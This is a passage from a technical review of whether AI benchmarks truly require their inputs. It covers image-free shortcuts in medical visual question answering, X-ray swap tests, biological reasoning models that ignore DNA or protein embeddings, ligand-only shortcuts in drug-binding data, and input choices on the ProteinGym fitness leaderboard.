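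The small model's result doesn't prove that the other models used the same patterns. The small model had 100,000 practice questions from the same source to learn them from, and the others may not have learned them. A multimodal model could have earned its lower score by looking at the X-rays. The result also doesn't show that radiologists are bad at their job, because medical training doesn't teach the patterns in a question bank.

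### Telling the model to guess

The usual way to find questions that don't need the image is to tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. A check of this kind was used to remove shortcuts from MicroVQA. Asadi and colleagues compared it with removing the image without telling the model, using GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. The model scored lower on all three benchmarks when it was asked to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it scored lower in 23 of the 30 subjects, higher in 5 and the same in 2.

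They attribute this to the model working in two ways. When it treats the image as missing, it reasons cautiously from clues that a person might also notice, such as an implausible option. When it treats the image as present, it describes an image that would fit the question, drawing on associations from its training, including patterns in the benchmark itself. They also found that naming the benchmark in the prompt made Gemini 3 Pro more accurate without images on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which fits this explanation.

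They acknowledge that they inferred this from the models' behavior and didn't examine what happens inside the models. A more mundane possible explanation is that the request to guess also asked for a written reason, and models may have had less training on prompts like that.

Under either explanation, the usual check misses some questions that a model can answer without the image. A model that receives no images can therefore score highly on a benchmark that passed the check, so designers should also test models by removing the images without telling them.

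### Does B-Clean depend on who does the cleaning?

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for repairing a benchmark for a particular group of models. First, every model in the group answers all the questions without the images. The evaluator then deletes any question that at least one model got right, and compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. The evaluator can also train a text-only model to find more questions to delete, though Asadi and colleagues skipped this step here.

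They tried it with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The arrows show accuracy with images before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

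About three-quarters of each benchmark was removed, but some of those questions may have been sound. Three models guessing independently at random would remove 58% of a sound four-option benchmark, because at least one of them would guess the right answer to that share of the questions. Ten such models would remove 94%.

The filter's results depend on which models are used. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro alone would have left 707 questions, while the three models together left 240. If the three had succeeded independently, about 219 questions would have remained. Their correct answers therefore overlapped little, which suggests that much of the filtering came from luck or from cues that only one model used. The overlap was larger on the other two benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, for example, independent successes would have left about 252 questions instead of 428.

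Cleaning also distorts the scores. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. A score below chance is possible because the filter keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the image. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero. The remaining questions therefore test whether the model can use the image to correct a wrong first guess, which is a narrower skill than understanding images.

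Asadi and colleagues report that rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks after cleaning. In both cases GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, but neither swap is convincing. The two were almost level on MedXpertQA-MM before cleaning. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 lost a substantial lead of 8 points, but it then trailed by only 1.1 points, or about five questions. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after cleaning.

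The paper says that B-Clean depends on the set of models and gives only a relative comparison. That makes it awkward for a public leaderboard, where each new model would change the test and every model's score. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes a check that doesn't depend on the models under comparison. The designer divides the test questions into several groups, trains a probe on the text of all the groups but one, and tests it on the group left out. Repeating this for every group gives each question a score for how easily its answer can be predicted from the text alone. As with any partial-input baseline, the result still depends on the choice of probe.

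### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

A benchmark can instead be designed so that the text alone doesn't help a model answer. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this for part of a set of 2,548 yes-or-no questions in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. For each of 13 findings, such as an enlarged heart, they asked the same question about 50 X-rays that showed the finding and 50 that didn't, so a model that sees only the question can't tell the two groups apart.

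The study tested eight systems, all with publicly available weights. Five were multimodal models, two were text-only controls that received just the question, and one was a simple classifier that used only image features. The study also calculated the scores for always answering "yes" and always answering "no".

The right-hand column of the table gives balanced accuracy on the 1,976 questions that need the image. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" and the accuracy on questions whose answer is "no", so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

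| System | Receives the image? | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy, image needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-26B | Yes | 68.8% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Yes | 65.0% | 61.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Yes | 58.2% | 57.4% |
| MedGemma-27B-text | No | 55.3% | 53.0% |
| Always "no" | No | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| Always "yes" | No | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Yes | 47.9% | 50.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Yes | 46.6% | 48.9% |
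| DeepSeek-R1-7B | No | 40.7% | 43.3% |

Three multimodal models beat the better text-only control, and two did worse. The three also beat the control on questions that required the image, by 4.6 to 10.4 points on those that both the model and the control answered. The image-only classifier did better than any of the three, scoring 66.0% on the 1,400 image-dependent questions it could answer.

The mix of questions strongly affects the results. In 452 of them the finding was present, so always answering "yes" would score 100%. The better text-only control tends to answer "yes" and scored 91.8% on those questions, 4.5 points more than Gemma. An evaluator using only those questions would have ranked a model given no images above the best multimodal one.

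Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether models used the image by replacing each X-ray with another patient's and keeping the question the same. In one version the correct answer was reversed, and in the other it stayed the same. The second version is a control, because a model might change its answer just because the picture looks different. Gemma changed 54% of its correct answers when the right answer changed, and 22% when it didn't. Qwen3-VL and MedGemma-1.5 showed similar gaps. Mistral changed 15% and 14%, so its answers barely depended on the finding in the X-ray. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question.

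Removing the image would have shown less clearly whether the models used it than swapping in an X-ray with the opposite answer. Qwen3-VL changed nearly half of its correct answers after such a swap, even though it kept 64% of them with no image, which on its own would suggest heavy reliance on the text. With no image, Gemma declined to answer any question about whether a finding was present. Given a photograph of a cat, it usually replied, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". When it did answer about a cat photograph, it always said "no", as did Qwen3-VL and MedGemma-1.5. A score without the proper image therefore depends on what a model says by default and how often that is right, as does the mirage score.

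The swap is also limited because two patients' X-rays differ in many ways, and a model might respond to a tube or a pacemaker that often accompanies the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. Gemma, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma-1.5 changed between 18% and 34% of their correct answers, compared with 3% to 10% when the black patch was in a far corner. This suggests the models rely partly on the right area. The rates for two radiologists who took the same test were 38% and 13%, so even experts often reach the same answer from the rest of the image.

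The comparison with radiologists is a reason to be cautious about the ReXVQA result. On 200 cases, half with the finding and half without, the two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%. On another 80 cases, all with the finding, LLaVA-Med scored 100% by always answering "yes", while three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%.

These eight systems are not the commercial models in *Mirage*, so the results don't show which of those models use their images. But the swap changes only the input, so an outside evaluator could run it on the commercial models through a company's public interface.

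### Reading an image with code

In the tests described so far, a model without the image had no way to find out what was in it, but that changes when the harness gives the model tools. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) contains 161 tasks in which a model has to interpret an image from a life-sciences laboratory, such as a protein gel or a map of a DNA molecule. The model receives only the image and the question, and it answers in its own words rather than choosing from options. The two best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, both scored 26.5%, and each got fewer than 17% of the tasks right in all three attempts.

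Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) uses the same tasks but lets models run code and inspect the image file. Gemini 4 Carbon came first, getting 64% of the tasks right in all three attempts. The difference can't all be attributed to the tools, because the leading models were also newer. Separating the two effects would require running the same model with and without the tools.

One task shows how a model can use code to read an image. The model has to find spot 22 on a protein gel and use the scale at the side to estimate the protein's molecular weight in kilodaltons. The correct range is 40–50. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the picture, looked at it and answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote code to measure the positions of the spot and the scale marks, and calculated about 48.7, which is also correct. Grok 4.7 looked at the image 20 times and incorrectly answered 50–70. It seems to have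 measured from the printed "22" and its pointer rather than from the faint spot.

An image file is a grid of numbers, and a program can turn those numbers into measurements that the model receives as text. A model that can't take images as input can therefore still get information about what an image contains. Artificial Analysis treats models without native vision as a separate case. These models have to decide what to measure without seeing the image. Grok's mistake suggests how hard that can be, since Grok could see the gel and still chose the wrong thing to measure.

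This is the reverse of a mirage, because the model has no vision but does use the image. Its success would be useful to a laboratory that only wants its gels read correctly, but it would be little evidence of visual perception. When a model has tools, an image-free baseline also requires the evaluator to delete the image file as well as switch off the model's vision.

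## Do biology models use the sequences and structures they are given?

Biology models often receive several descriptions of one object, such as a stretch of DNA and the name of the gene it comes from. This makes it harder to say what each input should contribute than it usually is with a chest X-ray and a question about it. If scrambling the DNA doesn't change the model's score, there are three possible explanations. The DNA may be *uninformative*, containing nothing that helps with the task. It may be *redundant*, because the gene's name already supplies the same information. Or it may be *informative but unused*, with useful information that the name doesn't provide but that the model never learned to extract.

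An evaluator can't tell these apart with an ablation alone. They also need a simple predictor, such as a linear probe, trained once on just the DNA and once on the DNA and text together.

| Explanation | Scrambling the DNA | Predictor with DNA alone | Adding DNA to the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uninformative | No change | Chance | No gain |
| Redundant | No change | Above chance | No gain |
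| Informative but unused | No change | Usually above chance | Gain |

Different training might help if a model fails to use a useful input, but it can't help if that input adds no information beyond the other inputs.

### Six models and four tests

A biological foundation model learns from a large collection of raw biological data, often by predicting hidden pieces of a sequence from the pieces around them. It turns its input into *embeddings*, long lists of numbers that other programs can use (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, *AI for Biologists*, 2026). Some recent systems feed these embeddings into a language model, which answers questions about the gene, protein or cell.

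In *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026) tested six systems that combine a language model with biological data.

| Model | Biological data | Accompanying text | Task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BioReason | Embeddings of normal and mutated DNA | Chromosome, gene and pathway | Name the disease, out of 37 |
| ChatNT | Embedding of DNA | Nothing about the particular sequence | Answer yes-or-no questions about the DNA |
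| BioReason-Pro | Embedding of a protein | Predicted functions, family entries, organism | List the protein's functions |
| Prot2Text-V2 | Embedding of a protein | Protein's name and type of organism | Describe the protein's function |
| Cell2Sentence-Scale | Cell's genes, listed by activity | None | Name the cell type |
| CellWhisperer | Embedding of a cell's gene activity | A gene list, in some tests | Name the cell type |

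The researchers scrambled one input at a time and made inputs conflict by taking them from two different genomes, proteins or cells. They also trained linear probes on the embeddings and compared the models' written reasoning with their inputs.

### Shuffled DNA and an unchanged score

Each of BioReason's 1,449 questions describes a mutation and asks which disease it contributes to. Fang and colleagues shuffled the letters in both of the DNA sequences that come with each question, which destroys the mutation but keeps the length and the mix of letters. Accuracy was 0.847 both before and after the shuffling.

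The shuffling did change the model's answers to 101 questions. Repeating an identical prompt never changed an answer, so these changes weren't random. But the unshuffled DNA didn't make the answers more accurate, since the shuffling turned 35 right answers wrong and 36 wrong answers right. The other 30 went from one wrong answer to another.

The benchmark itself explains much of this. Its 1,449 questions use only 186 different texts, and 1,284 of the questions have a text that always comes with the same answer. A lookup table of the most common disease for each gene in the training questions got 93.2% of the test questions right. On most of the benchmark, a model that had fully learned which answer goes with each text would gain nothing by reading the DNA.

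The other 165 questions are more revealing, because mutations with the same text can lead to different diseases. A predictor given only the text scored 0.708 on them. A linear probe scored 0.736 using the DNA embeddings and 0.735 using the converted version that the language model receives, so the information reaches the language model. Fine-tuned versions of BioReason still scored only about 0.42 to 0.58 on these questions.

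However, the probe beat the text by only about five questions, and that lead came from a single gene, PRNP, which accounts for 98 of the 165 questions. The probe scored 0.855 on the PRNP questions, which leaves an accuracy of about 0.56 on the 67 questions about the other five genes. The DNA looks informative but unused for PRNP, while this test gives little reason to think that it adds anything to the text for the other genes.

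### A second copy of the protein

BioReason-Pro gave a similar result on 14,102 human proteins. It scored 0.855 with the real protein embedding and 0.856 with the embedding of a shuffled sequence, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding a protein's functions without adding wrong ones. Shuffling the sequence changed the list of functions for 46.8% of the proteins, but about as many lists improved (11.2%) as got worse (10.8%).

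BioReason-Pro uses protein sequences at least indirectly, because one of its text inputs is a list of likely functions that a separate model, GO-GPT, predicts from the sequence. Fang and colleagues shuffled only the sequence used to make the embedding, the model's other source of sequence information, so GO-GPT still had the real sequence.

To test whether this second copy contained anything extra, they chose 540 proteins from families whose members differ in one property, so that the family entry alone couldn't give the answer. The scores below are the chance of ranking a protein with the property above a relative without it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

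| Property | Probe on original embedding | Probe on what the language model receives | BioReason-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enzyme activity | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.729 |
| Targeting to a part of the cell | 0.898 | 0.921 | 0.890 |
| DNA binding | 0.830 | 0.898 | 0.736 |

A probe given both the embedding and GO-GPT's list beat the list alone on all three properties, so the embedding wasn't purely redundant. The clearest sign of unused information is in DNA binding, where the probe on the language model's own input beat BioReason-Pro by 0.162. For enzyme activity, the same kind of probe did slightly worse than BioReason-Pro. The comparison also favors the probes, since each was trained on labeled examples of a single property, while BioReason-Pro had to list every function.

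### Which source wins a conflict?

Shuffled sequences don't resemble natural ones, so Fang and colleagues also created conflicts between real inputs. For BioReason, they paired the DNA from one question with the gene and pathway text from another.

| Model | Inputs in conflict | Input the model followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BioReason | DNA against gene and pathway text | Text, 97.9% |
| BioReason-Pro | GO-GPT's list against embedding and family entries | GO-GPT's list, 99.7% |
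| Prot2Text-V2 | Protein sequence against protein name | Sequence, 97.0% |
| Cell2Sentence-Scale | Cell's gene list against description of another cell type | Gene list, 93.7% |
| CellWhisperer | Cell's embedding against another cell's gene list | Embedding, 96.1% |

On BioReason's benchmark the text nearly always determines the answer, so a model that relies on it will do well. Relying on the text therefore isn't necessarily a mistake. Only the probes test whether favoring one input hurts a model's performance.

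Prot2Text-V2 is the best counterexample to BioReason, because it had a name to rely on and still followed the sequence. ChatNT's result is harder to interpret, although it looks more dramatic. One of its tasks is to recognize splice donors, which mark where a cell cuts the RNA copy of a gene, and shuffling the DNA reduced its accuracy on this task from 0.988 to 0.502. But ChatNT had no text about the particular sequence to rely on instead, and shuffling destroys most splice donors. A model that read the shuffled DNA perfectly would answer "no" almost every time and score about 0.5 against the original labels. The result still shows that a language model can get useful information from a DNA embedding.

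### More accuracy without more use of the sequence

BioReason and BioReason-Pro went through two stages of further training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

| Model and stage | Real sequence | Shuffled sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BioReason, fine-tuned | 0.823 | 0.814 |
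| BioReason, after reinforcement learning | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| BioReason-Pro, fine-tuned | 0.829 | 0.833 |
| BioReason-Pro, after reinforcement learning | 0.855 | 0.856 |

Both models improved as much with a shuffled sequence as with the real one. Fang and colleagues found no consistent link between accuracy and use of the DNA across 42 versions of BioReason.

A likely reason is that the text was always available during training. If the text is enough to get the answer right, training for right answers does little to teach the model to use the biological data, which is harder to learn from. The other models did not always have such text. Prot2Text-V2's training replaced the protein's name with "unknown" 80% of the time and independently did the same with the type of organism, so both were missing in 64% of cases. ChatNT, CellWhisperer and Cell2Sentence-Scale were trained without any such text.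 This difference in training fits the pattern, but Fang and colleagues present it only as an observation, because the six models also differ in design, size, task and data. Training one model with and without the text would properly test this explanation.

Accuracy and use of the input can also rise together. The larger version of Cell2Sentence-Scale named cell types more accurately than the smaller one (0.446 against 0.366) and depended more on the genes that distinguish one cell type from another. Deleting those genes lowered the larger model's accuracy by 0.319 more than deleting equally active but less distinctive genes did. For the smaller model, the difference was 0.223.

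The models' written reasoning gave little sign of whether they had used their input. BioReason starts its reasoning by stating which DNA letter changed. After reinforcement learning, it gave this change as T to C in all 145 held-out questions, and did the same when the DNA was shuffled. That answer was correct for 7.2% of the single-letter substitutions. In 23 of 53 conflicts, BioReason-Pro's reasoning described a property suggested by the family entries, but its final list omitted that property.

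### Rewarding the model for reading the DNA

Fang and colleagues then trained BioReason to state the changed letters correctly. They replaced the long reasoning in the training examples with one line giving the original and new letters, followed by the disease. The change was always at the same position in the sequence.

With short stretches of DNA, the new model named the right pair of letters in 67.1% of the held-out questions, compared with 8.0% for a model trained on the usual reasoning. Shuffling the DNA reduced the new model's score to 12.2%, so it was now using the embedding for this part of the answer. But shuffling reduced its accuracy on the disease by only 2.1 percentage points.

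Accuracy on the disease rose from 90.1% to 98.4% with the longer DNA stretches that the usual model also received. Shuffling removed only 2.8 points of that gain, so most of it must have come from something else, perhaps from the model having much less reasoning to write.

Even when reading the changed letters, the model trained on short stretches had mostly learned to recognize particular sequences. The test made this look like a general skill because it held out only the text, and 135 of its 145 questions used DNA that had appeared in training with different text. When the researchers added the validation questions and separated familiar from unfamiliar DNA, the model scored 69.1% on familiar DNA and 14.8% on unfamiliar DNA, where always answering "T to C" would have scored 11.1%.

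### Predicting drug binding from half of the pair

Many drugs work by attaching to a protein. A molecule that attaches to a protein is a *ligand*, and the strength of the attachment is its *affinity*, usually reported on a logarithmic scale where one unit is a tenfold difference. Since a ligand may bind tightly to one protein and hardly at all to another, a model given only the ligand shouldn't be able to predict affinities well across many proteins.

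The standard dataset, PDBbind, has almost 20,000 protein-ligand pairs with a known three-dimensional structure and a measured affinity. Researchers have usually trained models on it and tested them on a core set of fewer than 300 pairs. They report the correlation between predicted and measured affinities, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

*On the Frustration to Predict Binding Affinities from Protein-Ligand Structures* (Volkov, Turk and colleagues, 2022) presents a neural network that takes separate descriptions of the ligand, the protein and the contacts between them. The contacts should have mattered most, but describing them gave no advantage over describing the ligand or the protein. *ToxBench* (Liu, Leswing and colleagues, 2025) quotes results in which the correlation was 0.749 with the ligand alone and 0.687 with the contacts alone.

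Volkov's doctoral thesis, *Design and application of deep learning methods to structure-based drug design* (2023), compared the full network with two methods that only look up similar cases. One averages the affinities of the five training pairs with the most similar ligands, and the other does the same with the most similar proteins.

| Method | Core set | Pairs published later |
| --- | --- | --- |
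| Network with ligand, protein and contacts | 0.813 | 0.652 |
| Five most similar ligands | 0.663 | 0.509 |
| Five most similar proteins | 0.547 | 0.310 |

Volkov calls the simple methods almost as accurate as the network. That overstates how close their correlations were, but it is a fairer description of the typical errors on the core set, which were 1.51 units for the network and 1.62 for the ligand lookup. The lookups show how accurate predictions from memory alone can be on this test, though the network may have worked differently.

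With a correlation of 0.687, the contacts can't be uninformative. They were redundant on this dataset because so few of the possible pairs are in it. Volkov and colleagues measured this with the density of the training data:

D = number of observed pairs / (number of proteins × number of ligands)

For PDBbind, D is below 0.05, so more than 95% of the possible combinations of protein and ligand have no measurement. The training data therefore rarely show one ligand binding strongly to one protein and weakly to another. A model would have to use both the protein and the ligand to predict such cases correctly. *From Proteins to Ligands* describes the same bias toward the ligand in models that read the protein as a sequence or a map of contacts between its parts.

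A protein-only model has to predict the same affinity for every ligand that binds a given protein. In *MIRAGE*, a drug-binding study unrelated to the *Mirage* study of images, Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026) trained such models on PDBbind data. With a random split between training and test data, the correlation between predicted and measured affinity was 0.637 to 0.653. When they kept whole families of related proteins out of training, it fell to between 0.248 and 0.330, because most of the earlier score had come from recognizing the family.

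### Testing on unfamiliar proteins

With better data, information about the protein does help models. There is less evidence that they use the exact fit between protein and ligand.

One way to improve the data is to keep pairs similar to the test pairs out of training. Buhmann, Haddadin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving generalisability of 3D binding affinity models in low data regimes*, found that earlier attempts left a lot of overlap. In LP-PDBBind, a version of PDBbind designed to be "leak-proof", 3,526 of the 4,751 test structures involved a protein that was also in the training data. They made a stricter test from eight proteins and removed similar proteins and ligands from the training data.

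Models that used the structure of both protein and ligand beat a ligand-only model on this test, even with no training data on the eight proteins. Giving the network the protein and ligand separately, without showing how they fit together, made no consistent difference. The network may have inferred the contacts on its own, or it may never have learned to use them.

Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues give stronger evidence on both sides. On a widely used benchmark that keeps similar proteins apart, a model given only the ligand reached a correlation of 0.440, and the ligand's weight alone reached 0.436. Many published methods did no better than weight alone. But IPBind, a network that uses the structure, reached 0.732, a lead too large for the ligand to explain.

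They also tested Nesso-1, a newer type of model that predicts the structure of protein and ligand together. Its correlation was 0.446 higher on protein families with more than 300 structures in PDBbind than on families with only one. They compared it with a much simpler model that received the ligand and the proportions of amino acids in the protein, and that had not trained on the family being tested. The simple model's correlation was slightly lower on the large families than on the single-structure ones. On families with at most five structures, its correlation was 0.411, compared with 0.324 for Nesso-1. This suggests that Nesso-1 relies on familiar families, but the researchers acknowledge that rare families might also be harder for other reasons.

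### Filling in the missing pairs

Another approach is to make the data denser. Volkov selected the ten proteins with the most ligands, 2,030 pairs in all, and found that the network using contacts improved substantially. In *On Machine Learning Approaches for Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction*, Schapin, Navarro and colleagues (2024) filled some of the gaps by pairing proteins with ligands known to bind unrelated proteins and labeling these pairs as non-binding without measuring them. A ligand-only model that had rivaled the structural networks then got much worse on every test set, which was inevitable because the same ligand now appeared with contradictory labels. More usefully, the structural network could mostly tell those cases apart. Its performance held steady on two test sets and fell less than the ligand-only model's on the others.

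ToxBench contains 8,770 structures of one protein, the human estrogen receptor alpha. Its affinities come from detailed physical simulations rather than laboratory measurements. No ligand in the test set appears in the training set.

| Model | Input | Correlation | Typical error (kcal/mol) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemprop | Ligand only | 0.669 | 3.50 |
| AEV-PLIG | Ligand and protein structure | 0.790 | 2.65 |
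| DualBind | Ligand and protein structure | 0.844 | 2.39 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that their design makes models learn how protein and ligand interact. The structural models have a clear lead, but part of it comes from how the test is designed. The 8,770 structures contain only 699 different ligands, so each ligand appears about 12 times on average, in different positions or with different receptor shapes, and each version has its own calculated affinity. Chemprop is given only a diagram of the ligand's atoms and bonds, so it has to predict the same affinity for every version. Drug developers mostly want one reliable value for each ligand, and the lead might be smaller on that task.

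AI models may also have a new shortcut, which is to recognize which of three laboratory models of the receptor a structure started from. When Liu and colleagues compared their simulations with 67 laboratory measurements, they added 8.69 kcal/mol to the results from one receptor model and 6.11 to those from another. If the benchmark's labels leave out these corrections, as the description suggests, an AI model could gain accuracy just by recognizing the receptor model. Testing the AI models within each of the three groups of structures would show whether they do this.

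When a benchmark has only one protein, a good ligand-only score isn't evidence of a shortcut either, because the model should be learning from differences between ligands.

### When a useful input becomes harmful

*HonestAffinity* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2026) varied the inputs to one small network. The full version received a protein embedding from ESM-2, a foundation model for proteins, and a marker showing which parts of the protein form the ligand-binding pocket. A second version omitted the marker, and a third kept it but replaced the embedding with a simple code for each amino acid. The LP columns are three test sets from LP-PDBBind, and CASF-2016 is the usual core set.

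| Version | CASF-2016 | LP test 1 | LP test 2 | LP test 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding and marker | 0.747 | 0.507 | 0.496 | 0.433 |
| Embedding, no marker | 0.685 | 0.525 | 0.503 | 0.455 |
| Marker, no embedding | 0.713 | 0.531 | 0.538 | 0.497 |

The full version did best on the familiar test and worst on the other three. None of the three explanations for an unused input fits this result, because the network did use the embedding, and using it hurt performance on less familiar pairs. Wei and colleagues suggest that the embedding helps the network recognize protein families, which is useful only when the test contains families from the training data.

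The evidence that removal helps is stronger for the embedding than for the marker. The version without the embedding had a clear advantage on all three LP tests when the test pairs were resampled. Removing the marker improved results by only 0.008 to 0.023, which is within the variation between training runs. The experiment also can't show whether the network uses the protein and ligand together, because every version received the ligand and the full protein sequence.

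For Boltz-2, another model that predicts protein and ligand structures together, an added input had the opposite effect. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues tested how well it places ligands in 50 unfamiliar proteins, from families with a single known structure, and 50 familiar ones, from well-studied families. Given only the protein's own sequence, it succeeded on 2% of the unfamiliar proteins and 66% of the familiar ones. They then added an alignment of related sequences from other organisms, which shows which parts of a protein have changed together during evolution. Success on the unfamiliar proteins rose to 46%, while success on the familiar ones stayed at 66%. Much of the model's apparent inability to handle new proteins therefore came from a missing input, at least for finding where a ligand sits. The researchers didn't run the same comparison for how tightly the ligand binds.

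## When does adding an input change which method is best?

The leading methods for predicting how a mutation affects a protein differ in whether they use an alignment of related sequences, the input that helped Boltz-2 with unfamiliar proteins. Some use only the protein's sequence, while others use an alignment, a structure or both. Researchers have ranked dozens of these methods on the same experiments, which provides the fullest record of how adding an input affects a ranking.

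A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The mutations here replace one amino acid with another. In a deep mutational scan, a laboratory makes many variants of one protein and measures the *fitness* of each. Fitness is a loose term for whatever the laboratory measures, such as the protein's stability, its activity, or the growth of the organism that makes it. *ProteinGym* collects more than 250 of these scans, with millions of mutated sequences, and its main leaderboard uses 217 of the scans.

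### What a sequence, an alignment and a structure contain

A single sequence is a string of letters. A protein language model interprets it using general patterns learned from a large collection of other proteins.

An alignment adds the sequences of related proteins, lined up so that each column shows which amino acids have persisted through evolution at one position. If every related protein has the same amino acid there, changing it is probably harmful.

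A structure gives the protein's three-dimensional shape. It shows which amino acids are exposed on the surface and which are packed inside, where mutations tend to do more damage.

These inputs carry overlapping information. *Exploring Zero-Shot Structure-Based Protein Fitness Prediction* (Sharma and Gitter, 2025) points out that alignments and language models already carry some information about structure. ProteinGym's structures are also predictions from AlphaFold 2, which works from a protein's sequence and those of its relatives. Predicting a structure makes existing information easier for a model to use.

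The predicted structures even worked better than measured ones. Sharma and Gitter gave both kinds to ESM-IF1, a model that takes protein structures as input, and the predicted structure did at least as well in 46 of 61 scans. This may be because ESM-IF1 was trained on AlphaFold's predictions, or because some measured structures showed the protein in a different state from the one in the experiment.

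### Scoring a mutation without measurements

The main leaderboard is *zero-shot*, which means that the models receive none of the laboratory measurements. Their scores come from probabilities instead. For many models, the evaluator hides the amino acid at one position, asks for the probability of each possible amino acid there, and compares the replacement with the original:

score = log p(replacement) − log p(original)

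Suppose a model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.5 and two possible replacements 0.25 and 0.05. Each replacement's score is the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the original's. The scores are −0.7 and −2.3, so the model predicts that the second replacement does more harm. The method assumes that evolution has mostly removed harmful variants, so a sequence that is unlikely for a natural protein probably works less well. A structure-based model calculates the same probabilities with the protein's shape as an extra input. The simplest alignment methods count how often each amino acid appears in the alignment column for that position.

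*Spearman correlation* measures how well the predicted order of the variants matches the measured order. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of variants and d is the difference between a variant's two ranks. As with the drug-binding correlations, 1 is perfect, and a reversed order gives −1. If a model ranks four variants correctly except for swapping the middle two, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. Only the order counts, so a model can score 1 even if it exaggerates every effect.

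ProteinGym calculates this for each scan and averages the results for each protein. It then averages over proteins within each of five measured properties, and finally over the five properties.

### No single input wins everywhere

*A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (Tan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a new method, VenusREM2, with those on the official leaderboard. The table shows some of the methods. "Few relatives" and "many relatives" refer to proteins with the shallowest and deepest alignments.

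| Method | Input | Average | Stability | Activity | Few relatives | Many relatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESM-2 (650M) | Sequence | 0.414 | 0.523 | 0.425 | 0.338 | 0.513 |
| VespaG | Sequence | 0.458 | 0.533 | 0.493 | 0.427 | 0.511 |
| GEMME | Alignment | 0.455 | 0.519 | 0.482 | 0.446 | 0.493 |
| ESM-IF1 | Structure | 0.422 | 0.624 | 0.368 | 0.292 | 0.549 |
| ProSST | Sequence, structure | 0.507 | 0.653 | 0.476 | 0.465 | 0.580 |
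| VenusREM | All three | 0.518 | 0.650 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.577 |
| VenusREM2 | All three | 0.556 | 0.691 | 0.541 | 0.553 | 0.623 |

Methods that combine inputs lead, but the ranking of single-input methods depends on the property measured. ESM-IF1 beats GEMME by 0.105 on stability and loses to it by 0.114 on activity. That makes sense because a protein's stability depends heavily on how its parts pack together, while its activity may depend on a few positions that evolution has preserved for reasons other than stability.

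In the last two columns, GEMME beats ESM-2 when the protein has few relatives, even though GEMME then has fewer sequences to use. When there are many relatives, ESM-2 is slightly ahead. A likely explanation is that ESM-2 learned during training much of the information in large protein families' alignments, while a small family's alignment supplies information that ESM-2 had little chance to learn.

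ProSST and VenusREM give a cleaner comparison, because VenusREM is ProSST with an alignment added. The alignment raises the average score by only 0.011. It raises the score by 0.030 for proteins with few relatives and lowers it by 0.003 for proteins with many, so it is nearly redundant when a protein has many relatives.

VespaG does slightly better than GEMME on average without receiving an alignment. However, its developers trained it to reproduce GEMME's predictions, so it benefited from alignments during training. The inputs a model receives at test time are therefore only part of the information behind its answers.

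A leaderboard can also hide the value of an input if it leaves out the methods that use it. Sharma and Gitter note that the first release of ProteinGym had no structure-based models. The top three methods on the official leaderboard now all use structure.

Adding an input doesn't guarantee a large gain. When Sharma and Gitter combined ESM-IF1 with GEMME, the average was 0.460, barely above GEMME's 0.455. Combining ESM-IF1 with Tranception, which uses both a language model and an alignment, gave 0.489. The combination with GEMME stayed within about 0.01 of GEMME alone on every property, including stability, where ESM-IF1 alone does far better. GEMME's scores may have varied more than ESM-IF1's and so dominated the combined score. If so, the structure's information was available, but the way of combining the scores made little use of it.

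### Bigger models have not closed the gap

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, found that sequence-only models get worse beyond a certain size, which suggests that small size is not why they were behind. The ESM-2 models with 650 million and 3 billion parameters beat the one with 15 billion. In the xTrimoPGLM family, the model with 3 billion parameters beat those with 10 and 100 billion. ProGen3's versions with 1 and 3 billion beat those with 10 and 46 billion.

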